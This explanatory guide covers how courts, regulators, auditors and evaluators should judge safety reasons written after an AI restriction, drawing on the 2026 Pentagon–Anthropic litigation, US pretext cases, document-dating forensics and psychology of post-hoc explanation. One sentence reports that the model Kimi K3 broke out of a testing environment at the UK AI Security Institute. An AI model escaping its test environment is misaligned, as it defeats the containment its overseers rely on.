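# How external reviewers should weigh safety rationales written after an AI restriction was imposed

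## What a late safety rationale is and what a reviewer has to decide

A late safety rationale is a safety reason for restricting an artificial intelligence system that the decision-maker first writes down after announcing the restriction or putting it into effect. The restriction may be a ban, a suspension, a limit on who can use the system or a refusal to release it. A reviewer who took no part in the decision, such as a court, regulator, auditor or independent evaluator, then has to decide how much weight to give the reason. This is difficult because the reason may be sound, and the decision-maker may still have produced it only because someone asked for one.

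Two American disputes in 2026 show how a gap can open between a restriction and its written rationale. The Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced on 27 February that the Pentagon would designate the AI developer Anthropic a supply chain risk, but the memorandum containing the government's whole rationale is dated 2 March, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That court struck down the designation in August, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel one in September. Anthropic was still contesting the appeals court's ruling when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) appeared in November. In June, a Commerce Department export control directive led Anthropic to switch off two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers.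 Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic said at the time it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

Some restrictions have no such gap. When Google withheld its Gemini 4 Argon model from the general public on 30 September, it immediately cited safety concerns, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A reviewer could still doubt Google's reason, but not on the grounds that it came late.

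### Who restricts, and who reviews

Governments restrict developers with whatever powers they have, such as export controls for Fable 5 and procurement law for the Pentagon's designation. China's Ministry of Commerce took a slower route in October 2026, when it released a draft export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure or government networks, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Publishing a draft gives a ministry the chance to state its reasons before the restriction takes effect, unlike issuing an order that applies the same afternoon.

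AI developers restrict both their own models and their customers. Tencent cut cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Alibaba released its newest Qwen model without the weights, the internal settings users need to run and alter a model themselves. A user of OpenAI's coding tool Codex claimed that the company had banned their account after they used the tool to reverse-engineer Samsung televisions. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports that an OpenAI engineer, Tarun Gogineni, replied on X that such blocks were largely accidental and that a fix was under way. Although he replied after the event, he did not offer a late safety rationale because he did not defend the blocks.

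Government and company restrictions can be linked. Ding and Anderson describe the Chinese firms' limits as following the government's proposal, and if the coming ban prompted Tencent's decision, a reviewer of that decision has to look at the ministry's reasons too. Who made the decision still matters, because a government needs legal authority to act and usually has to give someone its reasons. A company that declines to sell a product often has no duty to explain why, unless a contract, a regulation or its own published policy requires it. A reviewer can therefore infer more from a missing memo at a ministry than at a company.

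Reviewers differ at least as much, both in what they can get hold of and in what they can do afterwards. In general terms:

| Reviewer | What it can compel | What it can order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Court | The decision-maker's file, and in some cases documents and testimony from outside it | Can declare the restriction unlawful, cancel it, forbid its enforcement, or send it back to be explained or decided afresh (a remand) |
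| Regulator | Whatever its statute lets it demand, usually documents and answers from the companies it supervises | Whatever its statute allows, such as fines or corrective steps; seldom anything against another arm of government |
| Auditor | What the contract or law behind the audit opens to it | Nothing; it reports, and can qualify or withhold its opinion |
| Independent evaluator | Usually nothing; it tests the system on the access that a developer or government grants | Nothing; it reports its test results |

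Among external reviewers, courts have the most access to evidence and the most power to act on it. In Anthropic's suit, the government compiled and certified the file behind the designation, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also admitted an email from outside that file because it bore on whether the stated reasons were genuine. The court's power was still limited, as its relief left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

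An evaluator can discover things that a judge won't find in a file. Ding and Anderson mention that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, broke out of a testing environment at the UK government's AI Security Institute. That is valuable to know about the model, but it doesn't help establish why a minister or a board acted some months earlier.

### Sorting the reasons

The *contemporaneous record* consists of the documents, made before or at the time of the decision, that show what the decision-maker knew and relied on. It includes a vendor's due diligence report on Anthropic dated the day before Hegseth's announcement, although the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence in that report of the risks the Pentagon cited.

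An *elaboration* is a later, fuller statement of a reason already in that record. For example, Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the March memorandum, complained in it that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. Three weeks later, he explained that he was referring to a meeting where, by his account, the company's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them for exceptions to Anthropic's usage limits.

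A *new reason* is one that appears nowhere in the record from when the restriction was imposed. For example, the government argued in court that ordinary procurement powers could not deal with the risk Anthropic posed as a subcontractor, but Michael had not raised this concern in his memorandum.

A later rationale can add a new reason even when it seems only to elaborate on the original one. A leading American example is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), on the ending of DACA, a programme that deferred the deportation of people brought to the country as children. The acting secretary of homeland security, Elaine Duke, had ended the programme solely because it was illegal. Nine months later her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, added that it was at the very least legally questionable and that ending it would avoid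 burdensome litigation. The Court held that doubt about the programme's legality was a different reason from illegality, because illegality presumably requires an official to act, while an official who is only unsure may choose not to. A developer would change its reason in the same way if it withdrew a model because the model had helped testers plan an attack, and later wrote that nobody could rule out such help.

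The *operative reason* is the one without which the decision-maker would not have imposed the restriction. If a developer withdraws a model on the day its insurer cancels cover, and would otherwise have kept selling it, the cancellation is the operative reason, even if the file also contains a worrying misuse report. American courts apply a similar test when someone accuses the government of retaliating against speech. Once the challenger shows that the speech was a substantial motive, the government must prove that it *would* have taken the same step anyway. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California stressed that proving it *could* have done so is not enough.

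The definition gives an awkward result when two reasons were each sufficient alone. Removing either would have changed nothing, so neither counts as operative. In that case, a reviewer should record that the safety reason was sufficient by itself. Proving the same thing is a defense for the government in a retaliation case.

*Pretext* is a stated reason that hides the real one. The California court concluded that the Pentagon claimed to fear sabotage but wanted to punish a critic, whereas the appeals court in Washington, applying a broader statute, attributed the parallel order to a contract term that Anthropic had refused, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises. A late rationale is not necessarily a pretext, because an honest official can be slow with the paperwork. Nor does a prompt rationale rule out pretext, because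 an official can write down a false reason on the first day.

### Two things that look like late rationales

New evidence for an old reason is not in itself a late safety rationale. Suppose a developer suspends a model because a user has reported a way around its safeguards, and the developer's testers reproduce the method ten days later. The developer already had its reason when it suspended the model, and the test only added evidence. It would be giving a late rationale if it claimed that the test had led to the suspension.

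The Pentagon's lawyers faced a version of this problem when they relied on a leaked internal memo by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that was highly critical of the department. The government's own index dates the article that published the leak to 4 March, the day after the formal determination, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California saw no sign that officials had known of the memo any earlier. The memo therefore could not have been a reason for designating Anthropic, whatever it proved about the company.

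The other kind of late rationale is an old reason published late. The Pentagon had its determination of 3 March on file before Anthropic sued, but disclosed the supporting documents only afterwards. Withholding a reason can be seriously unfair, because nobody can answer an accusation they have not seen, but it does not show that anyone invented the reason. The same caution applies to Fable 5. Anthropic complained about missing written support, but the Commerce Department may have had a file it did not share, or it may have had no file.

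### Motive, process and present risk

A reviewer has three questions to decide, and they call for different evidence.

The question of why the decision-maker imposed the restriction is about particular people at a particular time. Records from that time are relevant evidence, and so is how those people acted around the date of the restriction. A fact that nobody knew then cannot help explain the decision.

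The reviewer has to decide whether the official followed a proper process. This means checking that the official had the power to act, heard the affected party, gave reasons, and considered less restrictive measures, which are steps that would reduce the same risk while limiting less use of the system. A decision can fail this check even when nobody suspects the official's motive. In August 2026, the appeals court in Washington reviewed the Pentagon's labelling of the sensor maker Hesai as a "Chinese military company". It found only procedural errors and sent the label back to the department without cancelling it, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California notes.

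To decide whether the restriction is justified now, the reviewer needs to examine the system as it stands, current tests of it and the alternatives available today. The date when somebody first raised the concern is irrelevant to that question.

A late safety rationale can misstate why a restriction was imposed and still give a good reason to keep it. Say a developer closes a software firm's account on Monday because the firm has signed with a rival. On Thursday the developer's security staff discover that someone at the firm has been using the account to write working attack code, and on Friday the developer announces that it closed the account for safety. The announcement is false about Monday's decision, but the attack code is a good reason to keep the account closed, at least until the firm finds the person responsible. Locking out that one user might then be enough. A reviewer has to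 report both findings, because reporting only the pretext would give the attacker access again, and reporting only the danger would endorse a false explanation. Neither finding settles whether the developer owed the firm notice under its terms of service, which is a separate question of process.

The answers can also differ in the opposite direction, as when a developer withdraws a model because of a sincere, well-documented fear that later testing shows to be groundless.

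### Two starting positions

One camp would ignore late reasons altogether, because anyone can invent them. Seventeen former national security officials argued this in October 2026, when they asked the appeals court in Washington to reconsider its ruling. They wrote that "conclusion first and justification later is the hallmark of pretext", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Safety reasons are especially easy to invent for AI, because developers cannot fully explain how any large language model behaves, and anyone who wants to ban one can point to that. According to the California court, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque model. A reason that applies equally to every competitor cannot explain why an official singled out Anthropic.

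The majority's arguments in *Regents* hold even where nobody has lied. People affected by a decision can respond to it properly only if they get the real reasons in time. Nielsen gave her new reasons after three courts had found flaws in the original explanation, and the U.S. Supreme Court did not want litigants and judges to have to deal with reasons that kept changing. It didn't help that the new reasons came from the secretary herself rather than a lawyer, since "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". One could add that the next official has little reason to think before acting if a memo afterwards will do as well.

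The other camp answers that a danger is just as real if someone documents it late. If a model can guide a novice through an attack on a power grid, it could already do so when the ban was imposed, and it will still be able to if a reviewer lifts the ban because nobody had written down the danger by then. Emergencies also force people to act first and explain later. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the Pentagon but accepted that a government may freeze a suspected terrorist group's assets before hearing from the group, because the money could otherwise disappear.

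If the same official would sign the same restriction again next week, sending it back seems a waste of time. The government in *Regents* called this "an idle and useless formality". Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting on this point, agreed. He argued that the rule against late reasons limits only what lawyers may argue in court, and that agencies may still explain their decisions further.

The two camps are mostly answering different questions. Those who would ignore late reasons have the stronger argument about motive, and often about process, but their argument doesn't bear on whether the model is dangerous. Those who would admit late reasons are right that whether a model is dangerous doesn't depend on when someone says so. But they tend to assume the danger is real, which the reviewer has yet to determine, and late reasons have usually been tested less because nobody had to defend them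 when the restriction was imposed.

They come into serious conflict while the decision-maker is explaining the restriction properly or deciding again. Lifting the restriction in the meantime puts the public at risk if the late reason is true, while leaving it in place keeps out a developer who may have been wronged, because of a claim that no outsider has examined. Federal courts in California settle this by weighing how serious the errors were against the disruption that cancelling the decision would cause. In the Pentagon's case, an injunction had already suspended the designation for five months, and the government could not point to any resulting harm.

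## Establishing when each reason was first recorded

A reviewer cannot tell an elaboration from a new reason without two dates: when the decision-maker settled on the restriction, and when somebody first wrote the reason down. Finding them takes five steps, in this order:

1. Fix the moment of decision, which may come before the formal document.
2. List every reason that anyone has offered for the restriction, plus any that the file suggests but nobody has offered.
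3. Find the earliest dated trace of each reason.
4. Identify who wrote that trace and whether they took part in the decision.
5. Label the reason as contemporaneous, an elaboration or new.

In this invented example, an AI developer blocks third-party coding tools on 2 March from using a feature that lets its model act autonomously on a network, but keeps the feature in its own coding tool. The file contains six documents, and the labels below assume that the developer made the decision on the same day.

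| Date | Document (all invented) | Reason or evidence in it | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 February | Internal email about a rival's growth | Competition, which the developer never offers as a reason | Contemporaneous but unstated |
| 27 February | Test ticket, an entry in the system where staff log faults | The model scanned the network without being asked in 3 of 40 runs | Contemporaneous evidence of a safety concern |
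| 2 March | Notice to customers | Limited capacity | Contemporaneous |
| 16 March | Safety memo citing the ticket | The danger of unrequested scanning | Elaboration, with reliance unproven |
| 30 March | Retest | Unrequested scanning in 9 of 120 runs | Later evidence, not a reason |
| 10 April | Letter from the developer's counsel | National security | New |

### The decision may be older than the announcement

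The relevant date is when someone with the authority to impose the restriction decided to do so. That can be much earlier than the announcement, which shows only the latest possible date of the decision.

In the dispute over the 2020 US census, for example, the commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, decided to add a question about citizenship. His memorandum of 26 March 2018 said the Justice Department had asked for the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in voting. But according to Justia's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Ross had taken steps to bring the question back more than a year earlier, a week into his tenure, with no concern for voting rights. His staff then tried to get other agencies to request the data before they turned to the voting rights rationale. A reviewer who dated the decision by the memorandum would have found the Justice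 Department's request already in the file and labelled the reason contemporaneous. The trial court looked at when Ross had actually decided, and so called his reliance on the request a pretext, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

The same mistake could change the result in the invented case. Suppose the reviewer finds that an executive approved the cut-off on 24 February and told engineers to build it. The test ticket would then be three days too late to have prompted the decision, and the reason in the safety memo would be new. But an engineer's plan to cut off outside tools isn't a decision until the executive agrees to it.

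Often the evidence will only narrow the decision to a range of dates. The reviewer can then label each reason twice, once for each end of the range. Counsel's national security argument is new on either date, so the reviewer can label it without knowing the exact day. The safety memo's label changes between the two dates, so it is worth investigating further.

A file can also cover several decisions, and a document in it may have been written after one decision but in time for another. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Pentagon's memorandum on Anthropic came after two of the three actions the company challenged.

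### Finding the first trace and its author

The list of reasons should start with everything the decision-maker has told outsiders, including in notices, letters to customers, answers to regulators, interviews and court filings. The reviewer then adds any others that the internal file suggests. Listing an unstated reason doesn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing. In the census case, the Supreme Court called it typical for an agency to have "both stated and unstated reasons" for a decision, as quoted in LexisNexis' *Ross' Rationale for Census Citizenship Question 'Contrived'* (2019). The Court was troubled because Ross had stated only one reason and it appeared contrived.

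From there the reviewer should work backwards, searching for the substance of a reason rather than its wording, because a tester who writes "weird port scans again" in February may be describing what a lawyer later calls "autonomous offensive behaviour".

Tickets can show when staff noticed a problem, who read about it and whether anyone changed its priority. Test logs show what the model did, including in runs that nobody wrote up. Meeting notes and messages are the most likely places to find a decision-maker discussing why to act. Drafts and version histories are especially useful because they can preserve deleted reasons. If a draft of the 2 March notice mentioned scanning and a press officer removed the mention, the safety reason was under discussion before the announcement, even though customers never heard about it.

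Who wrote each record matters because an organisation's files contain the opinions of many people who had no part in the decision. An email about a rival's growth is weak evidence of the reason for a cut-off if a salesperson sent it to a colleague, but much stronger evidence if the executive who approved the cut-off wrote it or replied to it.

The name at the bottom of a document can be misleading too. The trial court's opinion in the census case, which the Department of Commerce (2019) reprinted in the appendix to its petition to the Supreme Court, describes how a Justice Department official, John Gore, ghostwrote his department's letter requesting the citizenship question. An earlier section describes a Commerce official, Earl Comstock, searching for "a Rationale and an Agency to Request the Question". A reviewer who read only the letterhead would have recorded the letter as an independent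 request from another department. A reviewer of the invented case can likewise ask who drafted the safety memo, who commissioned it and what they asked for.

### Why the test ticket proves knowledge but not reliance

The ticket proves that somebody at the developer knew about the scanning before 2 March, but not that the executive who approved the cut-off knew about it, let alone acted because of it. To show that the executive relied on it, the reviewer needs a link between the ticket and the decision, such as a message in which the executive mentions the scanning, an agenda listing the test result or an approval form with the ticket number.

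This requirement may rule out some real reasons, since a manager who sees an alarming test result and pulls a feature a few days later may not think to write down that one led to the other. It is still needed because a large developer has so many open tickets that someone who went looking for a safety reason on 16 March would have had a good chance of finding one. The ticket would look the same whether it had prompted the decision or been found in that search.

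The safety memo therefore counts as an elaboration only because its concern was already on file. The reviewer should record separately that nobody has shown the developer relied on that concern. A single label for the whole memo could also be misleading if the memo contains more than one reason. Suppose it also argues that outside tools lack a safeguard that the developer's own tool has. If no earlier document mentions that difference, the argument is new, and it is the one that would explain why the developer kept the feature for itself. It would help to know which tool the testers used in the 40 runs.

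Scanning occurred in 7.5 percent of runs in the retest, the same rate as in the original test. The larger sample makes that figure more reliable, but nobody could have relied on the retest on 2 March.

### How people fake dates, and how others catch them

A date is most trustworthy when the person who benefits from it could not have changed it alone. An email in another company's mailbox or a ticket on an outside vendor's server is therefore good evidence. A file's timestamp is weaker because it usually comes from the clock of the computer that saved the file. *SoK* (2020), a review of artificial intelligence in digital forensics, points out that reconstructing events from timestamps assumes that the timestamps are correct.

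That assumption can fail badly, as an English case about the origins of Bitcoin shows. Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist, claimed to be Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, and produced documents that seemed to show him working on it in 2007. In the High Court's *COPA v Wright Identity Issue Judgment Appendix* (2024), the judge examined the documents one by one and found every allegation of forgery proved.

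Wright presented one drive image, a complete copy of a computer's hard drive, as a time capsule from 31 October 2007. He had edited it in September 2023 on a computer whose clock was set back to that date. This made the files' dates convincing but left other traces. The original computer ran Windows XP, which doesn't keep a particular kind of transaction log, but the image contained such logs, and they recorded edits on 17 September 2023. Over 165,000 files had the right user identifiers for the original computer, but 71 of the documents Wright was relying on came from a different user account. One Word document dated June 2007 was created with a version of Word that Microsoft released in September 2007.

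After an expert for the other side had exposed his first set of documents, Wright switched to plain file formats that contain little or no information about their history. But he had prepared some of these files in Overleaf, an online editor that had stored his edits. The edit history showed that he had created a key file as a blank page on 19 November 2023 and changed it at least 211 times by 1 December. A reviewer should therefore ask to see a document in the system where its author wrote it, because a PDF of a safety memo can have any date at the top.

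The judge was more cautious about some handwritten minutes dated "Aug 07". The manufacturer's proof of the notepad dated from November 2009, but there was some doubt about when the pad first went on sale, so the judge assumed in Wright's favour that he could have owned one in 2008. He accepted that it might have been unsafe to call the minutes a forgery if they had stood alone. He still found that they were forged, partly because Wright had forged so much else and partly because the text showed hindsight. The notes gave a deadline that matched the month in which the Bitcoin paper came out, more than a year later. A reviewer can look for the same sign in a safety memo. If it is dated February but answers an objection that customers first raised in March, somebody wrote or revised it after the date it bears.

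Dates recorded with code need their own checks. A developer often imposes a restriction by changing software, so the change may be the best evidence of when staff began carrying out the decision. Many programmers record changes in Git, a system that stores successive versions of code. The timestamp on each saved change, or commit, comes from the programmer's own clock, which may be wrong, according to *Constructing Temporal Networks of OSS Programming Language Ecosystems* (2023). Programmers can also alter dates without meaning to deceive anyone. Git changes the timestamps when they rebase, a routine operation that reapplies old changes on top of newer code. *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks* (2022) concludes that the commit history of a copied project cannot give accurate dates for its patches. The history of the Go programming language begins with a commit dated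 1972, apparently as a tribute to an early "hello world" program, according to *A Replication Study on Measuring the Growth of Open Source* (2020).

Researchers often rely on commit timestamps even though people can forge them. *Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time* (2019) acknowledged this risk but used the timestamps because earlier studies had treated forgery as marginal. That is reasonable for research across a huge archive, but not for a dispute that depends on one commit by someone with a motive to backdate it. The reviewer should compare the commit's timestamp with the server's log of when the code arrived and when the change went live.

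Even a document written in good faith can have several dates. The Pentagon's notice to Anthropic was dated 3 March, but the company received it on 4 March, as Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court. The reviewer should record when each document was written, signed and sent, and use whichever date fits the question.

### Undated memos, silence and secret reasons

Reviewers shouldn't accept an undated memo as contemporaneous just because its author remembers writing it at the time. A safe rule is to date it from the first day someone else can be shown to have had it, unless its version history shows it is older. If the developer in the invented case hands over an undated paper on network risks along with counsel's letter, the paper counts as an April document for now. The reviewer should also ask the author to commit to a date, so that others can check it. Wright refused to give a date for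 his minutes.

Missing records are harder to interpret. A decision-maker who wrote nothing about safety may still have considered it, because small teams settle things on calls and people rarely write down what everyone in the room already knows. A missing document is better evidence when the organisation would normally have produced one. If the developer records its server load every hour and the figures show no shortage around 2 March, that counts against the capacity explanation in the notice. But the lack of a safety memo before 16 March is very weak evidence that safety wasn't considered if the developer never writes memos about feature changes.

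According to Chambers' *The Department's War with Anthropic*, the gap in the Pentagon's file was more revealing because the record suggested that officials had produced a legally required document entirely after the public announcement.

Some reasons are missing from the open file because publishing them would be dangerous. A developer may not want to describe a flaw that attackers could use, and a ministry may be relying on classified intelligence. Before labelling any reason as new, the reviewer should ask whether a closed file exists. If it does, the decision-maker can list its documents by date and author without revealing their contents, and someone with the right clearance can check the list against the originals. In the invented case, proof that the executive attended a classified briefing on 25 February could make national security a contemporaneous reason if the briefing covered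 the same risk. An unsupported claim that secret material exists should not change the label, but the reviewer should note that the label remains open to correction.

A decision-maker who expects this problem can give an outsider a cryptographic hash of the secret file on the day of the decision. The hash is a short code calculated from the file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. It doesn't reveal the contents to the outsider, but if the file later produces the same hash, the file must have existed in that form on that day.

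### What to ask for on the first day

Much of this evidence disappears quickly, so a reviewer should send a preservation request before working out which documents matter. In January 2024 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission updated their standard preservation letters to cover tools such as Slack, Microsoft Teams and Signal, because some can delete messages automatically and permanently. The letters now refer to "Collaborative Work Environments" and "Messaging Applications", according to JD Supra's *FTC and DOJ Update Preservation Obligation Guidance*. Other reviewers could use both terms in their own requests.

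A request to preserve documents doesn't have to wait for a formal inquiry. In January 2026 the European Commission ordered the social media platform X to keep all internal documents and data on its chatbot Grok until the end of the year, as GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents* reports. The Commission had not yet opened an investigation, and The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* describes the order as a preventive measure. An auditor or evaluator usually can't order this, but can still request it in writing and keep a record of the answer.

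For an AI restriction, the request should cover:

- the names of everyone who proposed, approved or carried out the restriction, and everyone they consulted;
- messages among those people, with automatic deletion switched off and a note of when that happened;
- memos, notices and drafts in their original format, with full version histories;
- tickets with their complete edit trails, including who viewed or reassigned them where the system records this;
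- logs from every relevant test, including clean runs and abandoned tests, with the model version, tools and settings used;
- the exact version of the model that the decision-maker restricted, so that someone else can repeat the tests;
- code changes, approvals and server logs that show when staff built the restriction and switched it on;
- calendar entries, attendance lists and notes for meetings about it;
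- commercial documents from the same weeks, such as capacity figures and analyses of competitors;
- a dated list of anything that the decision-maker is withholding as secret or legally privileged.

The request for documents should reach back well before the announcement. In the invented case, a request covering only 2 March onwards would miss both the email and the test ticket.

It should also ask who will check that staff are complying. In 2023, a federal court in California criticised Google in an antitrust case over its app store because the company had told employees to preserve evidence but "did nothing in the way of auditing or monitoring Chat preservation" (ruling quoted by JD Supra). A reviewer can guard against this by asking for a named person to check the settings and confirm in writing, within a few days, that automatic deletion is off.

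## How much a late reason proves

A late safety reason is weak evidence of why someone imposed a restriction, because a decision-maker would probably offer one whether or not safety was the real reason. An official hiding a commercial or political motive will want a respectable explanation. An honest official will also give a reason when a court or an angry customer asks for one, and psychologists have found that people can be sincerely wrong about why they did things.

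### How sincere people get their own reasons wrong

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the far-right pair over the far-left pair by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked whether it could have had an effect, almost everyone said no.

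People had no trouble answering the question. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often answer by working out what would plausibly cause someone to make such a choice, rather than by remembering their own thinking.

Another of their experiments supports this. They gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown, and cut a description of the baby's messy crib from some copies. The cut made no detectable difference to how moving students found the extract. Yet 86 percent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. The other students, who were shown the description only afterwards, predicted nearly the same effect, so reading it in the extract gave the first group no advantage over people who were guessing.

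A reviewer can ask whether a well-informed stranger could have written the late memo. A stranger could easily guess that a developer might cut off outside tools because its model scans networks without being asked, but not who raised the scanning at a meeting, what they suggested and who disagreed. The reviewer can also check details like those with others who were there.

A reason can be present, known and plausible without having had any effect, which is the problem with the test ticket in the running example. Nisbett and Wilson describe an older experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier gave people a puzzle they could solve by making a cord swing like a pendulum. When they got stuck, he casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier had first shown some of them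 a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord. All of these people said the useless hint had helped them and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

Nisbett and Wilson warn that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also accept that people will often be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. If a model breaks into a hospital's network at noon and an executive shuts it down at one, the executive is probably right to say that the break-in was the reason.

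Philosophers still disagree about what the stockings experiment shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who cite it as proof that introspection is untrustworthy are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal. Even if that is correct, the passers-by failed to name what had shifted their choices, and a reviewer looking for an operative reason needs that information.

It would help reviewers if false explanations sounded different from true ones. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested this with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs after the choice, handed over the rejected one and asked why the person had chosen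 it.

Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 percent. They detected it in at most 26 percent of trials, even counting suspicions they mentioned only in an interview afterwards. In the remaining trials, they explained a choice they hadn't made. Raters who didn't know which choices had been swapped scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference between those for real choices and those for swapped ones. Some participants cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman.

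So a reviewer shouldn't believe a late rationale just because its author is confident and specific. But Johansson and colleagues also found traces of the original choice in some of the explanations. In one type of answer, the participant praised a woman's smile when the face now on the table was solemn. A late safety memo can contain similar traces. If it describes a fault that existed only in a model's February version, which the developer had replaced before anyone wrote the memo, its author may be drawing on what people thought in February. The reviewer would have to rule out the possibility that the author copied the detail from an old ticket.

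### Remembering a danger as more obvious than it was

People who learn how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints the classic demonstration from 1975. Participants read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the likelihood of four possible outcomes. Before estimating, some also read a sentence saying which outcome had occurred. The sentence was usually false, but it raised the average estimate for that outcome in all 24 comparisons, by a mean of 10.8 percentage points.

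Telling people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. In a second experiment, participants were asked to answer as they would have done without knowing what happened, and they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher. Knowing the outcome also affected which facts people thought mattered. People who believed the British had won gave more weight to a line about British officers learning caution after defeats than people who knew no outcome did. In the same way, an engineer who read a test ticket in February as one fault among many may remember it as the obvious warning in April, after a retest has confirmed the problem.

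Fischhoff describes another study that is even closer to a late rationale. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered their estimates as higher than they were for events they believed had happened, and lower than they were for events they believed hadn't.

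Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a success from 2021 with 890 participants and failures from 2024 and 2025. The successful attempt repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome, the one most relevant to an official trying to recall an earlier state of mind. It would still be unwise to treat the 10.8 points as the likely error in an official's memory.

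People in these experiments were judging stockings, faces and old wars, with little at stake. A ministry that has argued about a ban for a week will have more to remember, and more people who can contradict one another. Reviewers therefore can't use the experiments to estimate how often officials get their reasons wrong, but the results are enough to rule out treating an official's evident sincerity as proof.

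Rationales are harder to weigh when an organisation uses a language model to draft them or even to make the decision. A model that drafts a memo on 16 March has no memory of 2 March. If a manager gives it the test ticket and asks why the company cut off outside tools, it will write a plausible answer from the ticket, so the reviewer should ask for the prompt as well as the memo. If a model made the decision, its written reasoning may leave out whatever drove its answer. But the reviewer can run the same model version many times on the original inputs, with and without the ticket, which isn't possible with a person. If the model recommends the cut-off equally often either way, the ticket probably made no difference, even if the written reasoning mentions it prominently.

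### Expecting questions before deciding, and facing them afterwards

Asking people to justify themselves can improve their thinking or make it worse. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the research on when each happens. Much depends on whether people have already committed to a position.

*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested this on 325 people. Participants wrote down their thoughts about four political issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons, either before or after stating their position. Some believed their answers were anonymous, while others expected to defend their views to another participant, whose politics they knew or didn't know. Trained scorers rated the complexity of the thoughts from 1 to 7. A one-sided argument scored 1, and an answer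 that recognised competing considerations scored 3.

| | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anonymous | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Expecting to face someone whose views they didn't know | 2.05 | 1.39 |

People who expected questions from a stranger thought in the most complex way if they had not yet taken a position, because they were trying to anticipate objections. If they had already taken one, expecting questions made them think more simply than people who expected none. Taking a position did not have this effect on anonymous participants, so the simpler thinking came from having to defend a position already taken. Tetlock told Beck (2017) in an interview that people in this situation "hunker down and raise the defenses".

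The differences are modest on a seven-point scale, and a complex argument isn't necessarily a correct one. But the result suggests that a late memo, written after the commitment and for an audience, is likely to give the points in favour of the restriction and omit others. A reviewer should look for what its author left out. In the running example, this would include the 37 test runs in which the model didn't scan anything, and any milder fix that the developer could have tried.

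The pressure probably increases when the audience is hostile. Tetlock and colleagues cite an experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. An official defending a ban in court may be in a similar position.

Reviewers should still ask questions. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, which discusses intelligence analysts, Tetlock and Mellers note that accountability has sometimes improved people's probability estimates and made them take contrary evidence more seriously, but has at other times made them defensive. Accountability helps most reliably when people expect the questions before they decide. A ministry that knows an outsider will examine every ban has a reason to look for objections early, provided it can't predict which answer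 the outsider wants to hear. In the experiment, people who knew their audience's politics before taking a position tended to move towards its views. An early memo written to please a minister may therefore be no more thoughtful than a late one, even though it is better evidence of what the ministry was thinking.

### Committing to a reason in advance

Scientists have a similar problem with explanations chosen after the event. Suppose a drug does nothing, but a researcher measures ten outcomes, each with a 5 percent chance of appearing to improve by luck. If the outcomes are independent, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will seem to improve. By reporting only that outcome, the researcher can make a useless drug look effective without inventing any data. Medical researchers guard against this by registering trials, which means stating publicly before the trial starts which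 outcome will count as success.

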